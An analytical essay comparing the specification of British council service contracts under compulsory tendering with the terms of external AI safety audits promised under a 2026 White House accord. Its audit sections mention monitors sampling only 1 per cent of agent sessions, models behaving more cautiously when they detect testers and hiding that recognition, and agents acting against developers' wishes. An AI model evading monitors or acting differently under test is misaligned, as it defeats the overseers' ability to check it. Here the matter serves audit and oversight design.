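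The Centre's *Tendering Increases Inequality & Poverty* (Public Service Action, 1995) reported that these councils had saved £16.4m a year, but that extra benefit payments, lost tax and related costs came to £41.2m. Scaled up to the whole country, the figures were a £124m saving for councils and a £250m loss to the public purse, a net cost of £126m a year. Central government bore 97 per cent of the losses, so a council could truthfully report a saving while taxpayers as a whole were worse off.

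Suppose a council cleaner in 1994 earned £3.50 an hour for 18 hours a week, which comes to £63 a week. The council cuts the job to 15 hours and saves £10.50. The cleaner now earns £52.50, which is below the £57 at which National Insurance contributions began, so neither she nor the council pays them. The Treasury loses the contributions and may also have to pay her more in housing benefit. If she loses the job, the Treasury may have to pay her unemployment benefit too.

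The Centre's national figure depended on assumptions about thousands of such cases. The Centre assumed that 24 per cent of those who lost their jobs claimed unemployment benefit, that a third of the workers had their hours cut from 18 to 15, and that wages fell by an average of 5 per cent for half the workforce. It called these estimates conservative. It also counted the corporation tax that contractors paid, but this came to only £4.6m nationally.

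The assumptions about individual workers are less of a problem than those about what caused the job losses and how long their effects lasted. The calculation attributes the job losses in these services to CCT, but councils were also cutting their budgets, and some of the jobs would have gone anyway. The Centre also counted the loss again every year, which is how it reached a total of £755m for the six years to August 1995. That is right only if the people affected found no other work and the money councils saved created no jobs elsewhere.

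A more basic objection is that a benefit payment is a transfer. The claimant gains what the Treasury pays, so the payment is not in itself a loss to society. Society loses the work that the unemployed person could have done. Cubbin and colleagues had accepted something close to this in 1987, when they argued that tendering benefited society to the extent that the freed labour and money went to something people valued more. Ganley and Grahl (1988) replied that this was a major concession at a time of mass unemployment. The same reasoning counts against the savings figures, because a saving from paying cleaners less is a transfer from the cleaners to the council.

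The Centre opposed CCT, so its assumptions need checking, but the Commission, which ordered the study, had no obvious wish to embarrass ministers. Clement (1995) reported in *Tendering policy has cost £126m* that the Commission had delayed the study, rewritten a hard-hitting summary and left the net cost out of its press release. Two years later, Raynsford conceded in an official answer that outside estimates varied widely depending on how researchers treated social costs. The £126m is therefore best read as an estimate of CCT's net cost to public finances if CCT caused the job losses and nothing replaced them.

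### Better methods, cheaper labour or less service

Walsh and Davis's study found an average saving of 6.5%, which would cut a £100,000 cleaning bill to £93,500. The council's accounts would show the same saving whether the cleaners had a better rota, were fewer and lower paid, or left some rooms uncleaned.

The best evidence that tendering saved money through better methods comes from refuse collection. Before tendering, many councils paid crews under "task and finish" schemes, which based the pay for a round on how long it was expected to take. When routes later changed or houses dropped out of a round, crews finished sooner for the same pay. Cubbin and colleagues identified two main sources of savings, which were ending these schemes and matching the size of crews and lorries to the area and the season. From the council's point of view these changes were plainly efficient, although a crew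 that used to go home early now worked a longer day for the same money.

It is hard to tell how much of the savings came from better organisation and how much from harder work. Szymanski and Wilkins found that when councils contracted out, the number of employees fell but spending per employee did not, which seems to rule out large pay cuts. They couldn't tell whether the remaining workers were better organised or worked harder and longer, and they later acknowledged that effective hourly pay might have fallen. Walsh and Davis attributed the higher productivity "largely" to staff working harder. In a 1990 study, Thompson traced 17 percentage points of the 22 per cent saving under private refuse contractors to higher productivity. In-house teams saved 17 per cent, but he could trace only 7 points of that to higher productivity and had no explanation for the other 10.

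Cheaper labour clearly accounted for a large part of the savings in cleaning and catering. The 39-council study found that average hours fell by 25 per cent in building cleaning and by 16 per cent in school catering. Some school staff lost up to a quarter of their annual pay because they were paid for only 39 weeks of the year. DSOs kept national pay rates in 84 per cent of the contracts they won, but all nine private firms in the study paid less. Women accounted for 96 per cent of the net job loss. Refuse crews, who were mostly men, generally received higher pay through bonuses.

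*Public Sector Restructuring and Regional Development* (Pinch and Patterson, 2000) cites Walsh and Davis's finding that one job in eight had gone across all the services. A fall in staff doesn't by itself show why the jobs went. A council might need fewer cleaners because they have better machines, because each covers more rooms, or because it has decided to clean the rooms less often.

The third possibility, less service, is the hardest to trace. Councils could save a quarter of the cost of refuse collection by having residents carry their bins to the kerb instead of sending crews to the back door, according to earlier research cited by Bello and Szymanski. Bello and Szymanski found no sign that CCT had caused a radical shift of this kind, which strengthens their case that refuse savings came from competition.

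Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. Pinch and Patterson argue that CCT gave councils with shrinking budgets a powerful means of cutting services and labour costs, because it made them itemise everything they did. Walsh and Davis also found councils where costs fell because of budget targets rather than competition. In CIPFA's Northern Ireland study, most of the savings came before tendering, when public bodies reviewed their standards and working methods. Such reviews can remove waste, but they can also lower standards. Milne found clear examples of lower standards in an early study of hospital contracts, where part of the saving came from closing a kitchen and making nurses clean their own rooms.

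### When a lower price is a gain

A lower price makes a service more efficient only if quality falls by a smaller percentage than the price. The cleaning bill that fell from £100,000 to £93,500 looks like a saving of 6.5 per cent. But if the cleaning is also 10 per cent worse, the council is paying the equivalent of about £103,900 for the old standard, a loss of nearly 4 per cent. If the cleaning is only 5 per cent worse, the council still gains, but by less than 2 per cent. To tell a gain from a loss, researchers would have needed to measure quality to within a few per cent, and nobody came close to that. The buyer of a cheaper AI safety audit would have the same problem, because they would need to know whether the auditor had looked as hard for faults.

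Comparing costs alone can also make a good contract look like a failure. Walsh found that street-cleaning costs had risen because councils were asking for higher standards, so residents may have been getting better value.

The limited evidence on quality depends heavily on whom the researchers asked. Of 36 council officers who answered Chaundy and Uttley, 20 thought refuse collection had improved, 12 saw no change and 4 thought it was worse. But officers who had helped to set up a contract had some reason to speak well of it. Service users were less happy. In an Audit Commission survey of 150 schools, nearly a third said contracts for services such as cleaning met their needs badly or not very well. That result is also hard to interpret, because nobody had asked the schools the same question before CCT, and a contractor may have delivered exactly what a poor specification required.

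Some councils began to require contractors to hold a quality-assurance certificate, but these certificates cover how a firm manages its work, not results such as how clean a floor is. Davidson and Bailey (1996) concluded that councils had become better at managing quality as a process, which did not necessarily mean the services had improved. Councils also found it hard to specify quality.

Boyne (1998), who reviewed the research as CCT was ending, called the evidence "sparse and methodologically flawed". He objected that the measures of both spending and quality were poor, and that most researchers had not allowed for other influences on cost. The last objection applies least to the refuse studies, which compared councils while allowing for differences in the service. It applies more to the surveys for the Department of the Environment. They covered more services, but by then nearly every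 council had to tender, so there was no comparable group that had faced the same budget cuts without CCT. Boyne concluded that neither the decision to impose CCT nor the likely decision to abolish it was based on solid evidence.

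## What council contracts could and could not specify

A council could not judge whether quality had fallen unless it knew what quality it had bought. A contractor owes only the work in the specification. If a council lists the streets it wants swept but forgets the back lanes, the contractor need not sweep the lanes until the council issues a variation order, a formal change to the contract, and pays extra. The Centre for Public Services' *A Handbook for Checking Specifications* (1995), a guide for council staff and trade unions, therefore urged councils to get the specification right before they advertised the contract. The Local Government Act 1988 required a detailed specification but left its content largely to the council.

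### Four ways to specify a clean street

A specification can fix inputs, methods, outputs or outcomes. Inputs are the staff, equipment and premises the contractor uses. Methods, which the Centre calls processes, cover how and how often staff do the work. Outputs are the finished service and its quality. Outcomes are the service's effects on the people or places it is for. The table gives an invented street-cleaning clause for each.

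| Type | Clause in the contract | What could still go wrong without a clear breach |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Two sweepers and one sweeping machine work in the High Street from 6am to 2pm | The sweepers work slowly or badly |
| Method | Staff sweep every street once a week, gutters first | A street swept on Friday is filthy after Saturday's market |
| Output | The High Street has no litter at 8am | Litter piles up from 8.05am |
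| Outcome | Dirt does not block the drains and cause floods | The drains flood and the contractor blames the rain |

Outcomes matter most to residents, but the Centre thought councils could rarely specify them, because a contractor only partly controls them. Councils usually turned them into targets instead. In housing, for example, keeping rent arrears at 5 per cent would be a standard the contractor had to meet from the start, while cutting them to 3 per cent within a year would be a target.

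England has a national output standard for street cleaning. The government's *Code of practice on litter and refuse* (2026), first issued in 1991, grades land from A (no litter) to D (heavy litter). It emphasises how clean a place is kept rather than how often it is cleaned. Inspectors still have to use judgement, since grade B means "predominately free" of litter apart from some small items. The code includes photographs to help them. The grades do not cover chewing gum trodden into the pavement.

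Sheffield City Council's *Service Standard 8*, a specification written after compulsory competitive tendering (CCT) ended, uses these grades and runs to 28 pages on street cleaning alone. The contractor must bring the busiest central streets up to grade A by 8am and again every hour until 5pm, Monday to Saturday. Bins there must never be more than 75 per cent full during the day. On the top two categories of street, the contractor must also remove chewing gum, which the national grades leave out.

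Sheffield asks much less for an ordinary residential road. The contractor must bring it up to grade B three times a year, and must restore it to grade A within 14 days if someone reports litter. A quiet road could therefore stay littered for months without a breach of contract if nobody complained. The council would still be answerable, because hiring a contractor does not remove its legal duty to keep the streets clean.

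### How much to write down

Councils had to decide how much freedom to leave the contractor. If they specified every task and method, bids would differ only in price. Specifying only outputs let firms look for cheaper methods, which was a large part of why councils invited bids.

The Centre for Public Services disliked specifications that listed only outputs, because a firm could then undercut an in-house bid that followed working practices agreed with users. It recommended a full description of the service, combined with method statements in which bidders explain how they would carry out selected tasks. It also suggested that officers and union representatives read the draft as a contractor would, looking for loopholes, and that staff try working to it before the council advertised the contract.

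Some of this advice was tactical. The first question on the Centre's list about how to divide work into contracts was which arrangement gave the in-house service the best chance of winning. The Centre also advised councils to withhold some information from contractors, so that they could identify firms that did not understand the service from their method statements. But it warned that vague wording led firms to underestimate the work and bid too low. A council that withheld information therefore risked hiring a firm that did not understand the service, at a price too low to cover its cost.

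A council that asked bidders for too much detail could break the rules against anti-competitive behaviour. An article on legal services in the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, advised councils to require method statements wherever the specification was based on outputs, but to demand only the information they needed to compare bids. In May 1996 the minister Sir Paul Beresford told MPs that private bidders for housing management and professional work thought many councils were frustrating competition "by any means at their disposal" (Hansard (1996)). So a council might write a long specification because it cared about quality, or because it wanted to deter outside bidders.

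Even a council with no such motive could not specify everything in a contract. Nobody drafting a five-year contract could foresee every change in technology or demand, and the Centre noted that contractors were usually good at finding wording they could dispute.

### A model of cost cutting and unwritten quality

Economists call a contract incomplete if it cannot describe or enforce everything the buyer cares about. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) uses a mathematical model to show when a government should contract out a service despite this problem.

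In the model, the government agrees a price for a basic service, and the supplier then puts effort into cutting its costs. This effort costs the supplier *e* and saves it *c(e)*, but reduces the quality of the service by *b(e)*, in ways the contract does not forbid. All three amounts are measured in money. Both sides can see the harm, but neither could prove it to a court, so they cannot write a penalty for it into the contract.

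The best level of effort gives the largest total gain, *c(e) − b(e) − e*. The supplier should keep cutting costs until a little more effort brings in only as much as it costs:

*c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*

Here *c′(e)* is the extra saving from a little more effort and *b′(e)* is the extra harm. A private contractor keeps the saving and ignores the harm, so it stops only when

*c′(e) = 1*

This takes it past the best level.

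An in-house manager needs the government's approval for any change. The two bargain over the gain that remains after the harm, so the manager has to take the harm into account. But the manager receives at most half of that gain, and less if someone else could carry out the idea. Hart and colleagues use λ, a number between 0 and 1, for the share of the gain that depends on this particular manager. The manager stops when

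*(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1*

This is short of the best level, even for an irreplaceable manager with λ = 1.

For example, let *c = 4√e* and *b = 2√e*. Then *c′ = 2/√e* and *b′ = 1/√e*. The best effort satisfies 1/√*e* = 1, so *e* = 1. The contractor chooses *e* so that 2/√*e* = 1, which gives *e* = 4. An irreplaceable in-house manager chooses *e* so that 1/(2√*e*) = 1, which gives *e* = ¼.

| | Effort | Cost saved | Harm to quality | Net gain |
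|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best level | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Private contractor | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| In-house manager, λ = 1 | ¼ | 2 | 1 | ¾ |

The contractor saves the most, but the harm and the effort cancel out the entire saving. (Hart and colleagues assume that harm grows at least in proportion to effort. The curve *2√e* grows more slowly, but the answers in the table are still correct for it.)

A council that looked only at prices would choose the wrong supplier here. If competition forces each supplier to bid just enough to cover its costs and effort, the contractor's price falls by 4 and the in-house price by 1¾. Contracting out then saves the council more than twice as much money, but the council also loses 4 in quality, so it is no better off than before.

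The result reverses if cost cutting does little harm. Suppose the harm is a quarter as large, so *b = ½√e*. The contractor still chooses an effort of 4, but the net gain is now 3, compared with about 2.3 under the in-house manager. With these curves, contracting out is better whenever the harm is less than a third of the saving.

Suppliers can also put effort into improving quality. A contractor has to negotiate a higher price for an improvement and gets half the benefit, while an in-house manager gets half or less, so contractors have at least as much reason to improve a service. In the model, a contractor always has lower costs than in-house provision, but its quality may be higher or lower.

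Hart and colleagues favour private refuse collection because they think the damage from employing worse refuse collectors, or neglecting the lorries, is probably trivial. They also favour private weapons makers, because a government can write clear performance requirements and needs new ideas. They are much more doubtful about private prisons, where hiring cheap guards can lead to violence.

The model omits some things that matter for councils. Its main version assumes a public-spirited government. Hart and colleagues add that politicians who take bribes will contract out too much, while those who reward public-sector unions will contract out too little. Conservatives suspected Labour councils of roughly the latter. The model also leaves out competition between suppliers once the service is running. A contractor loses money by letting quality slip if users can judge it and go elsewhere, but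 residents cannot choose who sweeps their street.

A direct service organisation (DSO) does not quite match the in-house manager either. The council could still veto a DSO's changes, but under compulsory competitive tendering (CCT) the DSO had to win work on price and earn a set return. Its managers therefore probably had more reason than those of an ordinary department to cut quality that the contract did not specify.

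### Evidence from prisons, ambulances and elderly care

Hart and colleagues had little evidence on quality. They cite a Tennessee report that recorded 214 injuries in a private prison over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 in two state prisons. The state still rated all three highly and thought differences in reporting might explain the gap. At an immigrant detention centre in New Jersey, the contract specified what kind of guards the operator should hire. The operator found it could hire people who had guarded goods in warehouses without breaking the contract. It did break the contract on training, and in 1995 the detainees rioted.

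A later study of ambulances fits the model more closely. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, compared private and public ambulances in Stockholm. The private ones cost less and did better on response times, which the contracts covered. But patients in private ambulances had a 1.4 per cent higher risk of dying within three years, or about 420 more deaths a year. Knutsson and Tyrefors also found signs that the firms had saved money by using lower-quality crews.

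Care homes provide evidence on the other side. The economist Mats Bergman and his co-authors studied elderly care in Sweden from 1990 to 2009, again using mortality to measure quality that contracts could not easily cover. They found that opening the service to private providers lowered both mortality and the cost per resident, and they credit competition as well as privatisation. It may help that families can sometimes choose a care home, while heart attack patients cannot choose an ambulance.

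Stockholm may also have written poor contracts. *Procure better*, a project by Knutsson and Tyrefors at the Swedish economics institute IFN, uses a change in Stockholm's ambulance requirements to test whether a more expert buyer can prevent the loss of quality. Councils may have written poor contracts too, since their first specifications were often written by staff who had never written one before.

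### Problems with council specifications

The evidence from councils consists mostly of complaints and surveys, and is much weaker than the ambulance study. The Centre for Public Services argued in its 1994 review that the policy had produced services "limited to what can be specified and monitored easily". The review did not measure how much councils had dropped from their services, so its claim is plausible but unproven.

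Some of the clearest complaints came from schools. In *Complaints over school tendering*, Crequer (1993) reported that head teachers in the Audit Commission's survey complained of unmown fields, full waste-paper bins, unswept corridors, and contractors who did not answer the telephone or turn up for promised visits. Most of these duties are easy to put in a contract, so the fault may have been in enforcement rather than in what the contracts specified.

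In another study, which the Centre cites, more than a quarter of head teachers rated their site services as poor or very poor. Some complained that the specification did not reflect what they wanted, and a better one would have helped them. It would not have helped others, who thought the specification was right but could not get the contractor to deliver it.

Walsh and Davis also found that describing work in a contract did not ensure that it was done well. Their interviewees reported a "noticeable failure to perform" in 96 per cent of cases for building cleaning, 88 per cent for grounds maintenance, 72 per cent for refuse collection and 48 per cent for catering. Building cleaning did worst, although it is among the easiest services to describe. These figures probably exaggerate the trouble, since a contractor could presumably count as failing because of one bad month. But they do show that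 even simple services could go wrong after the council had specified them.

Some of Walsh and Davis's interviewees feared that quality-assurance certificates could "institutionalise poor service". If a firm's manual told cleaners to mop a corridor once a week, and they did, the firm could keep its certificate even if weekly mopping didn't keep the corridor clean. American prisons had a similar problem. Their accrediting body had 463 standards, but these typically required a prison to have a written policy without specifying what it should say. Hart and colleagues saw some use in the written policies, because prisoners could complain if staff broke them.

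In *Why should local government show an interest in service quality?*, Davison and Grieves (1996) concluded from a survey across England and Wales that compulsory competitive tendering (CCT), the ISO 9000 quality standard and other external forces had influenced how councils balanced cost and quality more than any analysis of what customers needed had.

Councils and contractors often changed the terms after the award. According to the Centre for Public Services, some contractors won the work and then argued that they could not meet the specification, which reopened negotiations over the price. In other cases the council needed something it had left out of the specification. A variation order worked well enough if the council wanted more grass cut, but it was a poor remedy for a badly drafted specification, especially when money was short. By then the council was also bargaining with one firm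 instead of several.

Sometimes the council saved money by reducing the work it specified. The Centre found this particularly common where the in-house service had won the contract, perhaps because there was no outside company to demand compensation. It also argued that only service cuts and deductions for failures could plausibly explain why so many contracts ended up costing less than estimated. That seems too strong, since a dry summer, for example, also reduces the cost of mowing.

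Once a council had awarded a contract, residents had few chances to influence it until the next tender several years later, and the contractor could refuse any change that the contract did not provide for.

### What councils gained by writing standards down

Before CCT, many standards existed only as the habits of the people doing the work. A crew knew which alleys filled with rubbish and how often to visit them, but a new manager or resident could not look this up. To write a specification, client-side staff had to find out what the service did. The Centre for Public Services told them to record every existing standard, "written or unwritten", and to search tenancy agreements, committee reports and service charters for promises the council had already made.

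This was a real benefit, and the minister Nicholas Ridley had predicted it in 1987. The Centre accepted in its hostile 1994 review that councils had reviewed their services and published standards, though it complained that they had done so to satisfy CCT rather than local people. Whatever the councils' motive, a resident could now point to a published standard and ask why the council was not meeting it.

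Ministers sometimes confused the written standard with the service. In 1991 the environment minister Robert Key said standards under CCT were at least as high as before. The Centre objected that he was describing specifications, which showed what councils had ordered, not what they received. The objection is correct, but without a specification neither side could have shown whether the service fell short.

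### Which services were easy to specify

Refuse collection was probably the easiest service to specify. A council can list every address and collection day, and residents notice a missed bin the same morning. Street cleaning and mowing are almost as easy, because an inspector can compare a street with a photograph or measure the grass. Contracts for these services leave little unwritten, although the failure rates show that contractors often neglected the terms.

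Catering and leisure services were harder to specify. A council can set the nutritional content of a school dinner but cannot ensure that children will eat it. The Centre for Public Services pointed out that people using a sports centre care about the reception area and the atmosphere as well as the pool. A contract can fix the opening hours and the water temperature, but it is difficult to write an enforceable clause requiring the receptionist to be friendly.

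In housing management, targets that were easy to measure could do harm. A contract might set a limit on rent arrears and a deadline for reletting empty homes. A contractor could meet both by evicting tenants who had fallen behind, instead of helping them to claim benefits as a patient housing officer would have done. The council would see lower arrears and quicker lettings, and might not connect these results with the families who later needed emergency housing.

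Legal and financial work was even harder to specify. A council could count how many days a lawyer took to reply, or how many errors it found in a report. But it needed another competent lawyer to judge whether the advice was sound, and a mistake might not come to light for years. An AI safety audit is similar, because the client pays for a judgement it may not be able to check.

There is little evidence on how such contracts turned out. In 1998, Wilson found very little research on compulsory competitive tendering (CCT) for professional services. Ministers had settled the precise rules for this tendering only in November 1996, six months before they lost office. Researchers therefore know most about refuse collection, the council service that least resembles an audit.

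## What an AI safety audit engagement specifies

Under compulsory competitive tendering (CCT), a council had to write a detailed specification before it could invite bids. Six technology companies have promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but have so far published one sentence about what the auditors will do.

The sentence is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the Trump administration's new official term for AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A news agency report, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), gives almost the whole text. Each company promises four layers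 of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also stop the models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
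4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it created no new legal duties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord had no dates. In December the companies agreed some with the White House's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. (The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI.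 Elon Musk runs both.)

The companies will therefore hire their auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors are supposed to check. A careful company could sign a general contract in December and settle the details in February. But it might also ask the auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be checking its own work. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* about evaluators who helped design the controls they review.

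### What the signatories left open

Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may carry them out. Still, her main complaint is correct that the signatories did not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

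"Independent" can mean several things. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no shares in the developer and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, runs on donations and promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove, but it uses model access that the developers provide. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. A company could call any of these arrangements independent without breaking the accord.

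The scope is almost as open, because the areas "like" cybersecurity and biosecurity are examples and a company can decide what else to include. The accord covers models during training and deployment, but does not make clear whether a model that only employees use counts as deployed. Stan points out that the accord does not say when the auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive a report in 2028 and still have met the deadline. It would not have to publish the report either, because the accord only requires the auditor to report to the board committee. Yet the signatories said the four layers would give the public confidence.

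The auditor's one defined task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides how these are meant to operate. Suppose a developer sets a monitor to read 1 per cent of the sessions in which AI agents work on its code. If the auditor confirms that it reads 1 per cent, the control is operating as intended, even though an agent can misbehave unnoticed in the other 99 per cent. The quality certificates that council contractors held had the same weakness.

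There is a reasonable case for leaving the details out. A one-page accord could not contain a technical standard, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. It may also be too early for a good standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, a detailed contract signed this month could commit auditors to tests that are easy to run but give the public little information.

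### Who is party to an audit

Accountants already have a general standard for this kind of work, ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, an article by a firm that audits AI systems, lists the five roles it recognises:

| Role | In a typical frontier AI audit |
|---|---|
| Responsible party, who owns the thing under review | The developer |
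| Measurer, who evaluates it against criteria | Often the developer's own safety team |
| Engaging party, who commissions the audit | The developer |
| Practitioner, who gives the independent opinion | The auditor |
| Intended users, who rely on the opinion | The board, customers, insurers, regulators and the public |

A developer can fill three of the five roles, while most intended users have no say in the contract. They depend on the auditor to insist on terms the developer might prefer to leave out.

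### The terms a contract has to settle

An audit contract has to settle at least six things. The table gives an invented weak and strong version of each.

| Term | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or standard | The controls operate as intended | Named claims, which the auditor tests by criteria it has chosen |
| Models and uses | The latest released model | Every model in use between two dates, including those that only staff use |
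| Access | Documents that the company selects | Model internals, any relevant record, and private interviews with staff |
| Time | The auditor reports by launch day | A minimum number of working days, with more if the company is late with information |
| Publication | Only if the company agrees | The auditor publishes, and the company may remove only listed kinds of information |
| Validity | No end date | The finding lapses on a set date or after a major change |

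Auditors can hardly test a claim until someone decides what would count as evidence against it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, not just confirm the ones the company picked. They also want the company to be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusion.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a check on the results an AI system produces, usually after release, and "assurance" for a check on both the results and the process behind them. By these definitions, the accord's external audit is mostly a process check. The paper argues for checking both, because a good process can still produce a harmful system, and a system can test well even if the process behind it was careless. It also cites earlier research that found the standards for evaluating AI systems minimal or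 very broad. Its proposal sets out best practice for each stage, but it was tried on a document-tagging tool and a housing allocation tool, not on a frontier model.

The choice of models matters because a developer's most capable systems may not be on sale. METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. An auditor who tested only released products would have missed these agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the assessment window as 16 February to 16 March, so readers can tell which period the findings describe.

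### Access to models and people

Anthropic has given METR the fullest access that any developer has publicly described. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools.

Auditors mainly need access to people, according to the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he says an auditor given only documents gets no further with a million of them than with none. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, because nobody else could check that role properly.

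But auditors who share an office with the staff may come to like them. Chiodo worries that auditors will go to the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the idea "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A contract could reduce this risk by rotating the auditors or having a second team, based elsewhere, review their conclusions. Giving the auditors less access would also reduce it, but would make them rely more on what the company chose to tell them.

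Developers also have reason to limit access, because an outsider with a copy of a model's internals could leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise information too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then have to trust the summary or find a way to test the system that wrote it.

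Even full access to a model does not guarantee a fair test. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The average effect was small, Krywko reports, but models were more cautious with users who appeared to be AI lab employees. Newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised someone. Chiodo concludes that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that reading random conversations would help anyone anticipate new problems. A contract that provided for both planned tests and records of ordinary use would at least let an auditor compare them.

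The buyer of an AI safety audit has to specify the conditions of the test as well as its subject, because an AI model might behave better while it is being inspected. This problem doesn't arise when a council inspects a street after it has been swept, because the inspector's arrival can't change how well the work was done.

### Time, publication and expiry

Audit contracts are rarely public, so it is hard to say how much time auditors usually get. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Auditors may miss faults if they have to finish before a launch, but without a deadline they may not report until the product has reached millions of people.

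METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a well-documented example. METR assessed one section of a report that Anthropic had published in August. That section concerned the company's models as of 15 July, nearly four months before METR published its review on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of AI speeding up its own development.

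Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. The critics Krywko interviewed disliked redaction rights in general. Chiodo said that a company which reserves them in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei had promised that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expected decisions about redactions to be political and commercial.

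In this case the right to publish made a difference. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate as an estimate, but without an outside reader the public could not have known how close the estimate was to two. Readers still had to trust much of METR's judgement because they could not see the evidence behind it.

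An audit can also go out of date within days, as Brundage and colleagues point out, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Suppose an auditor finds on 1 March that a developer's agents cannot reach the open internet, and on 10 March the developer connects them to it. Unless the finding lapses under the contract, the developer can go on quoting it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to expire automatically when one of them fails. They propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, further reviews after a major release or incident, and continuous monitoring of fast-changing software.

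### The four assurance levels

Two audits can cover the same models and reach the same conclusion but deserve different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show this difference. They describe how far the auditor could check the company's account, so an audit at the highest level, AAL-4, could still conclude that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

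| Level | What the auditor can do | What the auditor must still take on trust | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Reach conclusions mainly about a particular system | Much of the information the company supplies | Best existing practice; recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information and assess risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements, but still some | Recommended soon for the developers closest to the state of the art |
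| AAL-3 | Examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | That the company is not carrying out a serious and well-hidden deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Its own methods, but no longer the company's honesty | Not yet feasible |

For example, a developer might say that it has no model more capable than the one it is about to release. At AAL-1, an auditor would probably have to accept this. At AAL-2, the auditor might check the statement against training records and interview the staff who ran the training. A developer determined to hide a model could keep it out of the records and tell its staff what to say. To rule this out, the auditor would need a way to account for all the developer's computing hardware, which is partly why the highest levels are so difficult.

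Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because most outside assessors in January 2026 worked from public information and publicly available products. The few with non-public access usually got it through individually negotiated contracts, and the terms were rarely public. There was no established standard for how developers should treat assessors. Even the best assessments therefore relied partly on information the developer chose to provide.

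Anthropic cooperated with METR's review of its 2025 report on sabotage risk. METR received an unredacted draft of an internal critique and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. METR had to trust Anthropic's answers, and because it could not publish them, readers had to trust how METR used them.

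The October 2026 arrangement, in which METR staff work inside the company, looks closer to AAL-2. That may be a fast improvement, although it covers only one developer and began recently. The accord does not specify a level, so the other signatories could hire an auditor who accepts nearly all of the company's claims without checking them. A higher level also would not correct a badly chosen question. For example, an auditor at AAL-4 could establish beyond doubt that the monitor reads 1 per cent of sessions without assessing whether that is enough.

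### What developers want from outsiders

A year before the accord, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described three uses for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They can confirm a developer's own test results, use different methods to test its conclusion, or supply expertise it lacks.

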